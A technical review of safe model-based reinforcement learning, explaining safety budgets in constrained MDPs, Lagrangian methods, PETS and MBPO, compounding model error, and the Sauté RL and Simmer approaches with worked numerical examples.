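# Safe model-based reinforcement learning with MBPO and PETS: safety budgets, lost performance and the difficulty of certification

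## Background: safety limits, learned models, MBPO and PETS

Safe model-based reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error, using a learned simulator so that they need less real experience, and keeps harmful behaviour under a limit that a designer sets in advance. Much of the work builds on PETS (2018) and MBPO (2019), two general-purpose methods that don't account for safety.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, possibly with some randomness. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the total reward collected. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

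A small wheeled robot may have to cross a floor to reach a marked goal. Its state is its position, speed and distance-sensor readings, its actions are motor commands, and its reward at each step is how much closer it has moved to the goal. The shortest path to the goal runs through a hazard zone, and an agent that learns from this reward alone will take that path. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) includes a task of this kind, Point Goal, in a set of simulated benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. The harder levels have smaller goals and more hazards.

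The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every step in the unsafe zone. The designer then has to guess how many metres of progress should offset a second of danger, and learns only after training how much danger that guess allows. Tomilin and colleagues (2025) tried this with a standard algorithm in *HASARD*, a benchmark in which agents see through a camera. The algorithm reached some trade-off between reward and danger, with no guarantee that the danger stayed below the threshold.

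### A budget in place of a penalty

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formulation that goes back to a 1999 book by Altman, keeps the two quantities apart. It has states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward r(s, a). To these it adds a safety cost c(s, a), a nonnegative charge at each step for unsafe behaviour, and a safety budget d, the most safety cost that may accumulate in one episode. The problem is then:

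maximise E[ Σ r(s_t, a_t) ]  subject to  E[ Σ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over episodes and the sums run over the steps of one episode. Suppose the robot pays a safety cost of 1 for each step inside the hazard zone and has a budget of 25, which is also the threshold in the *CRAX* experiments. It may then spend 25 steps per episode in the zone. The budget is there to be used: an episode with a safety cost of 24 counts as no worse than one with a cost of 0, and if the extra steps in the zone buy reward, the best policy will take them.

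Many papers also multiply the terms at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly count, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

### Average, CVaR and almost-sure constraints

The E in front of the safety cost means that the constraint applies to the average, so the mean over episodes must stay within d, but single episodes may exceed it. Tomilin and colleagues call this the most widely adopted form of constraint in the field. The invented figures below show how much it permits. Each row gives the safety cost of ten episodes under a different policy for the robot, with d = 25.

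| Policy | Safety cost in ten episodes | Mean | Mean of the worst two | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 65, 80 | 20 | 72.5 | 80 |
| Edge | 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 19, 20, 20, 28 | 17.2 | 24 | 28 |
| Detour | 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 14.8 | 23 | 24 |

All three policies satisfy the average constraint. The shortcut policy does so even though one of its episodes exceeds three times the budget, because eight low-cost episodes offset two with very high costs.

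A constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad tail. CVaR is the mean of the worst cases, here the worst fifth, and the constraint requires that mean to stay within d. The shortcut policy now fails by a wide margin, while the edge policy passes, since its two worst episodes average 24. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, worked out learning algorithms for this kind of limit, and for the related chance constraint, which caps the probability of going over budget. The usual formula for the CVaR of a cost X is the minimum over ν of

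ν + E[ max(X − ν, 0) ] / (1 − α)

with α = 0.8 for the worst fifth. For the shortcut policy ν = 15 attains the minimum, and the expression comes to 15 + 5 × (0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 65) = 72.5, as in the table. (Papers differ on whether α denotes the tail or everything outside it, so a quoted α needs checking before anyone compares two results.)

An almost-sure constraint is stricter still, because it requires the limit to hold in every episode with probability one. The edge policy's single episode of 28 is enough to break it. The detour policy has not broken it so far, but no finite number of test episodes can prove that a policy satisfies it. If a policy goes over budget in one episode out of a hundred, a test of ten episodes will miss the fault 90% of the time, and a test of a hundred will still miss it 37% of the time.

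In trained agents, too, the safety cost of a single episode can differ from the average. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, ran two standard methods for average constraints on a simulated double pendulum whose safety cost was tied to its task performance. Both methods met the limit on average, but their policies prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The safety cost therefore varied widely between episodes, and some episodes resembled those of an agent with no constraint. The environment was deterministic, so randomness in the dynamics cannot explain the variation.

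### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to enforce an average constraint comes from classical optimisation. It attaches a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and turns the CMDP into a game between two players:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of  E[return] − λ ( E[safety cost] − d )

If a policy exceeds the budget, the second player can make the score arbitrarily low by increasing λ. If the policy stays within budget, the second player does best to set λ to zero, which leaves only the return. The best policy in this game therefore solves the constrained problem.

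In practice, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy for a while on the combined reward r − λc and updating λ. To update λ, it measures the mean safety cost C of recent episodes and sets λ to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a small step size and d is the safety budget. For example, suppose λ starts at 0.5, with η = 0.01 and d = 25. If C is 45, 30 and 20 in three successive rounds, λ rises to 0.7, rises to 0.75, then falls to 0.7. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats λ as a learned penalty for violations. Unlike a fixed penalty, it adjusts until the mean safety cost matches the budget.

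However, λ adjusts late. In the example, it kept rising after the policy began to improve, because the cost was still above 25. By the time the cost falls below the budget, λ is too high and the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. λ then falls, and the cost climbs again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this oscillation as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. In *HASARD*, the Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-learning algorithm, stayed close to its thresholds but did not meet them consistently, because the changing multiplier caused fluctuations. It also often earned the lowest reward of the methods tested. A variant that updates λ with a PID controller, a feedback rule common in industrial control, kept to the limits more reliably there.

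Oscillation depends partly on tuning, but two other limitations are built into the method. First, it learns that a policy is too dangerous only from episodes that were too dangerous, so it allows training violations, which are breaches of the limit in the real environment while the agent is still learning. Second, the policy's input usually includes the robot's state but not how much of the budget has been used, so the policy behaves the same after using 24 units as after using none. Sootla and colleagues fixed this by adding the remaining budget, called the safety state, to the agent's input.

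### PETS: planning with an ensemble

PPO and its Lagrangian version are model-free, meaning they improve the policy directly from experience, and they need a lot of it. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, with a very fast simulator and no reason to use fewer. A physical robot that takes 50 steps a second would need about 116 days of uninterrupted driving to collect the same experience, and every safety violation during training would involve real hardware.

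Model-based methods fit a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then try out actions in the model. How far to trust its predictions depends on two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as the wheels gripping a little differently each time on the same patch of floor. More data helps to measure this randomness but cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If the robot has never driven in the far corner, its handling there is unknown, but a few visits would provide the missing data. A cautious controller needs a safety margin to allow for randomness. When the uncertainty is epistemic, it can also avoid the unfamiliar area or explore it to collect data.

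PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling, represents the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) start with one trial under a random controller and train neural networks on the recorded transitions. Each network predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state, rather than a single value. The training loss for one transition is the squared prediction error divided by the predicted variance, plus the logarithm of that variance. A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so it lowers the loss only where errors are large. The predicted variance therefore settles near the real scatter of the data, which captures the randomness of the environment.

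The predicted variance is meaningless away from the data, because no term of the loss constrains it at states the robot has not visited. Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or grow towards infinity there, so they clamp it to the range found in training. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they use an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the data. The networks agree where data are plentiful, but nothing forces them to agree far from the data, so their disagreement is used as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

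To predict the outcome of a sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling its next state from one network's prediction. In one version, each particle keeps the same network for the whole sequence. The scatter among particles that share a network then reflects the environment's randomness, and the scatter between the networks' averages reflects epistemic uncertainty. In the other version, each particle draws a new network at every step, which mixes the two sources of scatter.

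The score of an action sequence is its predicted total reward, averaged over the particles. A plan that sends 18 particles quickly to the goal and two deep into the hazard zone can therefore still score well.

PETS searches for a good action sequence with the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of random sequences from a probability distribution, scores them in the model, refits the distribution to the best few (the elite), and draws again from this narrower distribution. Chua and colleagues compared the method with plain random search on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Both methods scored 2,500 candidates per decision in the true simulator instead of a learned model, so only the search differed. The cross-entropy method, with five rounds of 500 candidates, clearly outperformed random search, with one round of 2,500. Safe planners later changed how this kind of search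 ranks its candidates.

The robot then executes only the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, observes its new state, and plans again from there. This is model predictive control (MPC). Replanning limits the damage from a bad forecast because each new plan starts from the observed state, but it requires a lot of computation. With a planning horizon of 25 steps, choosing a single real action takes 2,500 × 20 × 25 = 1.25 million one-step predictions. After each trial, PETS adds the new transitions to its data and retrains the ensemble.

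On the half-cheetah task, PETS needed one-eighth as much data as soft actor-critic, a strong model-free method, and 1/125 as much as PPO. The choice of model affected performance more than the method of propagating uncertainty did. Probabilistic ensembles did best on nearly every task, and single networks without a variance output did worst.

### How one-step errors grow

In a 25-step plan, each prediction after the first starts from the model's own previous output, which is already slightly wrong, and adds a new error. The total error depends on how much the system grows or shrinks existing errors. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 1 cm and the system multiplies the existing error by a factor L at each step. After H steps the error can reach 1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1) centimetres, which for L above 1 is roughly L^H/(L − 1), the form Bista gives.

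| Factor L | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 cm | 3.4 cm | 4.5 cm | 4.9 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 1.0 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.1 | 1 cm | 6.1 cm | 15.9 cm | 57.3 cm | 164.5 cm |

If the planned path clears the hazard zone by 30 cm, the forecast in the bottom row is usable for ten steps but worthless for twenty. The same model, with the same one-step accuracy, would be accurate enough at any horizon on the system in the top row.

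Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on simple linear systems of varying stability. The prediction error levelled off after a short time on stable systems, grew quickly on systems near instability, and became too large to plot on unstable ones. Across their experiments, the system's dynamics affected long-range error more than the model's design did. They report that planners in the field mostly look 20 to 30 steps ahead, with little checking of whether the model is still accurate at that distance. A low one-step error is therefore poor evidence that a model will be accurate over a long plan, unless something is also known about the system's stability.

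### MBPO: many short rollouts

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) trains a policy on short imagined sequences. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) describe an algorithm that repeats the following loop.

1. Train an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks, of the same kind as in PETS, on all real transitions so far. The networks predict the reward as well as the next state.
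2. Take a step in the real environment with the current policy and store the transition.
3. Draw 400 stored states at random. From each, run the current policy for k steps inside the model, picking a network at random for every step, and store these model rollouts separately.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times with soft actor-critic, then return to step 2. After 1,000 real steps, go back to step 1.

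Soft actor-critic trains two kinds of network, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given state. The actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates and receives a bonus for randomness, which keeps it exploring. In MBPO, soft actor-critic learns from a mixture of real and imagined transitions, and the imagined share can reach about 95%, according to *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024).

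MBPO's central idea is to start each rollout from a state the robot has actually visited. An episode may last 1,000 steps, but the model only has to predict a few steps from each of the real states along it. The trained policy acts without search, so MBPO has to apply a safety limit during training, whereas a planner like PETS can check each plan just before acting on it.

Janner and colleagues back the design with a bound on the return that a policy can lose between model and reality. Let ε_m be the model error and ε_π the policy shift, that is, how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Both are distances between probability distributions, 0 for identical ones and 1 for ones with no overlap. With r_max as the largest possible reward per step, the true return is at least the return under the branched rollouts minus

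2 r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

The terms with ε_π shrink as k grows, because longer rollouts include more of the states the new policy would reach. The term with ε_m grows with k, because every imagined step adds model error. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the bracket by γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) and raises it by ε_m/(1 − γ), so another step helps only while γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.05 and ε_m = 0.045, the best length is 11 steps. With ε_m = 0.06, it is zero, so it is better not to use the model.

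This version assumes that the model's error is known on the states the new policy will reach, but training only controls the error on data from the old policy. When Janner and colleagues allow for that, the penalty for an extra step rises from ε_m to ε_m + 2ε_π. This always exceeds the gain, so the bound is tightest when the model isn't used at all. They justify using the model with experiments, in which the error did rise as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly the more data the model had seen. The worst-case allowance was therefore too pessimistic.

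The bound is useful as a guide to design but too loose to serve as a guarantee. Even with the favourable figures above and a reward of at most 1 per step, it permits a loss of 994 on a task whose discounted return cannot exceed 100. The same proof would apply to a safety cost, with the maximum cost per step replacing r_max, but the resulting bound would be just as uninformative for a budget of 25.

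In practice, short rollouts did well. On the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO took 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that soft actor-critic reached in 3 million.

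Those results come from one family of tasks, OpenAI Gym. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine, it often did worse than soft actor-critic alone and on several tasks never improved on a random policy. They used only single-step rollouts, so compounding error could not be the cause. The model's one-step error was above 100% of the true value on the failing hopper tasks, compared with below 25% on the Gym tasks.

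A follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traced the failure to two details of the model. The rewards in these tasks are small compared with the state variables, so a network trained on both together learns the rewards poorly and predicts values near zero. Predicting the change in state, as PETS also does, inflated the model's variance. Rescaling the targets and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat soft actor-critic on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. The same changes fixed the same fault in two descendants of MBPO that filter or reject imagined data when the ensemble is uncertain. Safe variants could also be affected, since a learned safety cost would presumably be another small output of the same network.

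### How an optimiser exploits the model's errors

Model errors would compound even if the actions were chosen at random. Planning and policy training add another bias because they choose actions by their predicted outcome. Suppose 500 candidate plans would all actually earn a return of 100, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The plan that looks best will have an estimated return of about 130. Although the estimates are right on average, the one for the chosen plan is about 30 too high because the search selects the largest overestimate.

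The same problem affects safety limits. If all 500 plans have a true safety cost of 30 and the same errors apply, about 154 will appear to have a safety cost below 25 and pass the check, even though they are all unsafe.

Real optimisers do worse than this example, since they can move towards the largest errors. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, point out that ordinary safeguards against overfitting do not help, because they guarantee accuracy only on states like those in the data, and policy optimisation moves towards states where data are scarce. When they trained a simulated swimmer on a single learned model, its predicted return rose during policy optimisation while its real return fell, a failure called model exploitation. If the model, for want of data, predicted unusually good grip in one corner of the hazard zone, the robot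 on the floor might route every plan through that corner.

How easily a planner can exploit a model's errors depends on the task and the optimiser. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) compares the rewards a model predicts for optimised plans with the real rewards. The optimisers did not exploit the model on the cart-pole, which has one action variable, but a gradient-based optimiser did so easily on the half-cheetah, which has six.

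An ensemble is the standard defence, since an error that favours the agent in one network is less likely to appear in all of them. Kurutach and colleagues drew each imagined step from a randomly chosen network and stopped updating the policy once fewer than 70% of the networks predicted an improvement. Performance kept rising as they increased the number of networks from one to 5, 10 and 20. An ensemble does not protect against errors that all its networks share, which are quite possible when the networks have the same architecture and most of the same data.

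Short horizons also help. Janner and colleagues found that predicted and real returns on the Hopper were highly correlated, and that across tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner that improves its actions by gradient steps inside a learned model, shows similarly small gaps between predicted and real returns on a swing-up task, which the paper attributes to a short horizon and replanning at every step. But both checks compare only returns. If a policy strays far into the hazard zone in one episode out of fifty, the mean return hardly changes, so a model can predict the return almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the episodes that exceed the safety budget.

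## Sauté RL: putting the remaining budget into the agent's state

Sauté RL (safety-augmented reinforcement learning) turns a problem with a safety budget into an unconstrained one. Sootla and colleagues add the unspent budget to the agent's state and replace the reward with a heavy penalty once the budget has run out. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified problem. The aim is to satisfy the safety constraint almost surely, meaning with probability one.

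The agent needs the extra state because the right move can depend on how much of the budget it has already used. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that can take either of two routes through a hazard zone. Both routes stay within budget, but they cross. Suppose the budget is 25 units, the first route uses 20 before the crossing and 4 after it, and the second uses 3 before and 21 after. A robot that stays on either route uses 24 units, but one that switches from the first to the second at the crossing uses 41. A policy that receives only the robot's position cannot distinguish between the two arrivals at the crossing. The safety state adds the remaining budget, which is 5 units after arriving by the first route and 22 after arriving by the second.

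### From one limit to a limit at every step

Let l_t be the safety cost at step t and γ_l a discount factor for safety costs, which may differ from the one for rewards. With a budget of d, the constraint on a single episode is

l_0 + γ_l l_1 + γ_l² l_2 + … ≤ d

Safety costs are never negative, so the running total never falls. If the final total is within d, every earlier total was too. The single limit on the whole episode is therefore equivalent to a limit on the running total at every step, which an agent can check as it goes. This would not hold if good behaviour could reduce the total, because the total could then exceed d and later fall back within it.

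Sootla and colleagues take the unspent budget before step t, divide it by γ_l^t, and use the result as the safety state z_t. It follows a simple rule:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − l_t) / γ_l,  with z_0 = d

Because of the division, the next z depends only on the current z, state and action, so z can be added to the state. Without it, the rule would also have to include the time, since a cost at step t is weighted by γ_l^t in the total. Dividing by a positive number does not change the sign, so the agent is within budget exactly when z ≥ 0.

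For example, take d = 3, γ_l = 0.9 and three steps that cost 1, 2 and 1.

| Step cost | Safety state from the rule | Discounted total so far | Unspent budget | Unspent budget ÷ γ_l^t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | (3 − 1) / 0.9 = 2.22 | 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.9 = 2.22 |
| 2 | (2.22 − 2) / 0.9 = 0.25 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 1 | (0.25 − 1) / 0.9 = −0.84 | 2.8 + 0.81 × 1 = 3.61 | −0.61 | −0.61 / 0.729 = −0.84 |

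The two calculations give the same result when unrounded values are carried forward, and in both the third step breaks the limit. The safety state is the largest cost the agent can incur at the current step without going over budget. Before the third step it was 0.25, and that step incurred a cost of 1.

Discounting changes what a budget permits. With γ_l = 0.99 and d = 25, a robot that avoids the hazard zone for its first 138 steps could then stay in it forever, at a cost of 1 per step, and its discounted total would never exceed 24.98. Sootla and colleagues set γ_l to 1 in all their Sauté experiments, so z falls by the cost of each step.

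In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tested both versions in their own agent, and the discounted one did substantially worse than every other variant. They suggest this is because benchmarks set their limits on undiscounted totals and because repeated division by γ_l stretches the range of values the agent has to learn. At γ_l = 0.99, an unused budget of 25 would grow to about 187 after 200 steps and about 579,000 after 1,000.

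### The reshaped reward

Once z is in the state, the constraint can move into the reward:

r̃(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and −∞ if z < 0

A policy with any chance of going over budget now has an expected return of minus infinity, so every policy with no such chance beats it. Algorithms cannot train on infinite numbers, so Sootla and colleagues replace −∞ with −n, where n is a large constant that the designer picks. Once z becomes negative, it stays negative, so the agent receives −n at every remaining step of the episode.

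Sauté RL can be implemented as a wrapper around the simulator, without changing the learning algorithm. The wrapper resets z at the start of each episode, subtracts each step's safety cost, and replaces the reward with the penalty n when z turns negative. It also divides z by the budget, so that the agent's input starts at 1. Sootla and colleagues applied the wrapper to PPO, its forerunner trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and soft actor-critic. They also applied it to MBPO and PETS on a pendulum task. Unlike the Lagrangian method, Sauté RL has no multiplier that lags behind the policy, and its only new setting is n.

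### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 2 of the paper covers finite penalties and rests on three assumptions:

- The reshaped reward is bounded and measurable, and where it jumps it takes the higher of the two values.
- The set of actions is compact, as it is for motor commands with a minimum and a maximum.
- Transitions are weakly continuous, meaning that a small change in the state or action changes the distribution of the next state only slightly.

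Sootla and colleagues consider these assumptions mild, and a Gaussian next state with a continuous mean and variance meets the third. But z is part of the state, so the safety cost has to vary continuously too. It does in their pendulum tasks, where the cost falls to zero at the edge of the unsafe region. A fixed cost of 1 per step inside a hazard zone jumps at the edge, so the theorem as written doesn't cover it.

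Under these assumptions, the optimal value function satisfies the Bellman equation for every finite n:

V_n(s, z) = max over a of { r̃_n(s, z, a) + γ E[ V_n(s′, z′) ] }

The best return achievable from a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. Critics like the one in soft actor-critic learn from this relation, so they work unchanged on the modified problem. The optimal policy depends only on s and z, not on the rest of the history. Theorem 2 also shows that V_n converges monotonically to the optimal value of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows.

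By Theorem 3, an optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint if its expected return is finite. A finite expected return rules out any positive probability of going over budget, because any chance of an infinite penalty would make the average infinite. Among policies that never go over budget, the reshaped return equals the ordinary return, so the same policy is best for both problems.

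The guarantee therefore covers only an exactly optimal policy for an infinite penalty, under the true dynamics and the true safety cost. It also requires that a safe policy exist, and noise can make that impossible. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, adding it to the robot's position at every step gives every policy a tiny probability of spending 26 steps in the hazard zone and breaking a budget of 25. Every policy then has an expected return of minus infinity, and Theorem 3 does not apply. The networks in PETS and MBPO predict Gaussian next states, so an almost-sure constraint can be impossible to satisfy in the learned model even when it can be satisfied in reality. In their navigation tests, Sootla and colleagues fixed the position of the hazard, which the standard tasks place at random, to avoid including unsolvable problems.

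With a finite n, even the optimal policy may take some risk, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy never goes over budget. That policy has a return of at least 0. A policy that has gone over budget by step T with probability p has a return of at most

[ 1 − p (1 + n) γ^T ] / (1 − γ)

The optimal policy must do at least as well as the safe one, so its p is at most 1 / ((1 + n) γ^T). With n = 200 and γ = 0.99, its chance of going over budget is at most 1.4% by step 100 and 3.7% by step 200. Raising n lowers the bound but never brings it to zero. Sootla and colleagues note that in some settings a large n may approximate the infinite penalty badly, since Theorem 2 covers values, not the policies that attain them. A trained neural network is not exactly optimal for any n, so the bound above does not apply to it.

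### Experiments and ablations

Sootla and colleagues trained each agent five times and tested each run on 100 episodes. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic stayed within budget in every test episode. The Lagrangian versions and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds an average constraint into each TRPO update, exceeded the budget in at least some episodes. Even with no violations in 500 episodes, an agent's true violation rate could still be about 0.6%.

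Sauté TRPO kept to its budget less reliably on Point Goal, a navigation task with a budget of 20, where a few test episodes went over. In the training data, it had a return of 2.77, compared with 2.96 for Lagrangian TRPO and 2.89 for TRPO with no constraint. Lagrangian TRPO had a mean safety cost of 19.2, just inside the limit, but its 90th percentile was 52. Sauté TRPO had a mean of 0.19 and a 99th percentile of zero, so it used none of its budget in at least 99% of episodes. The remaining episodes must have had an average safety cost of at least 19.

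The ablations used a double pendulum with 200-step episodes and a budget of 40. The first varied the penalty.

| Penalty n | Mean return | Mean safety cost | 95th percentile of safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Even n = 0 kept at least 95% of episodes within budget. An agent that overspends with n = 0 earns nothing for the rest of the episode, which is already a strong deterrent because rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers in safety cost, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because penalties of that size are far larger than the ordinary rewards. In theory a larger n is always safer,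 but the benefit stops somewhere around a thousand times the reward scale.

The second ablation removed the penalty and the safety state in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved like plain TRPO. Removing the safety state made it collect much less reward and leave a good part of the budget unused, because it could not observe how much budget remained and had to be cautious enough for the worst case. This did little harm on the single pendulum, where every test episode started from nearly the same position and the budget ran down in the same way each time, so the agent did not need to observe it. A test with little variety in its starting states can therefore hide the need for the safety state.

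Because the budget is the starting value of z, a designer can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except that some episodes exceeded the budget. Drawing a new budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode kept policies within budget more reliably than training only at 60.

### The objection from dynamic programming

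Moghimi and Ávila Pires argue that almost-sure constraints are a poor fit for dynamic programming, the family of methods that solve a problem through its Bellman equation. They cite a 2025 proof by Ávila Pires and colleagues that dynamic programming cannot optimise an indicator (1 for staying within a limit, 0 for exceeding it) in infinite-horizon discounted problems. An indicator jumps at the limit, so an arbitrarily small cost arbitrarily far in the future can change it, and looking ahead a finite number of steps is not enough to determine its value.

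Theorem 2 establishes the Bellman equation only for finite n, so this does not contradict it. Sootla and colleagues say in their appendix that they cannot claim the equation holds in general once the penalty is unbounded. The objection concerns the limiting problem, which gives Sauté RL its guarantee but which the agents in the experiments never solve.

The flat penalty also causes a practical problem. It is the same whether the agent exceeds the budget by 1 or by 100, so an agent that has already gone over learns little about how to do better. Moghimi and Ávila Pires describe a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues that scales the penalty with the cost. But it applies the entire accumulated cost at the step that crosses the limit, so the critic has to fit a sharp jump.

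Their own agent, called utility-constrained policies (UCP), also takes the remaining budget as an input but does not change the rewards. A separate critic learns the whole distribution of future safety costs, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit on the expected excess, E[max(X − d, 0)], where X is the safety cost of an episode. A limit of zero would be equivalent to the almost-sure constraint, because X could then never exceed d, but the expected excess counts a small excess for less than a large one. In practice UCP allows a small tolerance. The table gives results on CarGoal1, a navigation task, with a budget of 25.

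| Agent | Return | Mean safety cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP, trained on many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP, trained on one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average constraint, with remaining budget as input, many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average constraint, without remaining budget as input | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

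Limiting the excess made violations rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them, and it reduced return by 9% to 18% compared with the agent in the last row. The agent trained on many budgets achieved a higher return than the one trained for a single budget, but went over budget about thirteen times as often.

### Why exact solutions are hard to compute

The theorems behind Sauté RL show that a safe optimal policy exists and what it depends on, but not how long it takes to find. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study that question for constraints that must hold at every step with probability one, which is the same requirement as Sauté's when costs are nonnegative. They too find that the current state alone is not enough, and that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends on the state and the accumulated cost. However, computing even a non-trivial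 approximation to the optimal policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method works for all such problems unless P = NP.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible budgets. Suppose an agent chooses 30 times between two actions with different costs. If the costs are arbitrary decimals, they may add up to more than a billion different totals, and the best next action can differ for each. If every cost is a whole number from 0 to 10, there are at most 301 totals, and a computer can work through them all. McMahan and Zhu prove that problems with a finite number of states become tractable in this way when the precision of the costs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

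They also give efficient algorithms for a relaxed goal. If the largest possible cost is not too big, these algorithms can find a policy that matches the optimal return and exceeds the budget by an amount as small as the designer likes. A designer who will accept a budget of 25.1 instead of 25 may therefore have a much easier problem. Sauté RL avoids the count by treating z as a continuous input to a neural network, which interpolates between budgets. This makes training feasible on large problems, but it doesn't bound how far the result is from the safe optimum.

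### Violations during training

Sauté RL does not address safety during training, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge. The agent discovers the penalty by going over budget, and early policies do so often. Their follow-up method, Simmer, starts with a smaller budget than the real one and raises it during training. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets produced smaller bursts of safety cost early in training.

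Simmer can follow a fixed schedule or adjust the budget automatically. One version uses a PI controller, which adjusts the budget based on the current gap between the scheduled budget and the measured cost, and on the sum of past gaps. Another uses Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, to choose after each round whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. On the pendulum, both versions went over budget in far fewer training episodes than Sauté PPO with a fixed budget. The PI controller did better than Q-learning, but it needs a sensible schedule to start from.

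Sootla and colleagues also tried Simmer with a fixed schedule of budgets (10, 15, 20 and 25) on six navigation tasks with average constraints, and compared it with a PID-controlled Lagrangian method that had a budget of 25 throughout. The safety cost per step over all of training was 22% to 30% lower with Simmer. Most of this reduction follows from the schedule itself, because if the four stages are equally long, the average budget is 17.5, which is 30% below 25. Simmer's final return on CarGoal1 was 24.0, compared with 27.5 for the fixed budget, but the two were close on most of the other tasks.

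Adding the safety state helped even without a schedule. On the pendulum with an average constraint, Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging at its default settings, while the same algorithm with the safety state as an input almost never violated the average limit. But no version of Simmer removed the initial burst of violations. Sootla and colleagues see no way to avoid it without further assumptions about the environment, and they list the lack of provable guarantees as a limitation.

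Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, do prove a limit on violations during learning, though for a weaker constraint. Their tasks never end, and the limit applies to the long-run average, so good behaviour at one time can offset bad behaviour at another. The extra state v is the net violation so far. In place of an infinite penalty, the reward becomes

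r + Φ(v) − Φ(v′)

where v′ is the net violation after the step. The function Φ is zero when there is no net violation, grows quadratically at first, and then grows in a straight line. Its slope is bounded, so the penalty in one step is too. When the terms are summed over time, all but the last cancel, leaving the total reward minus Φ of the final violation.

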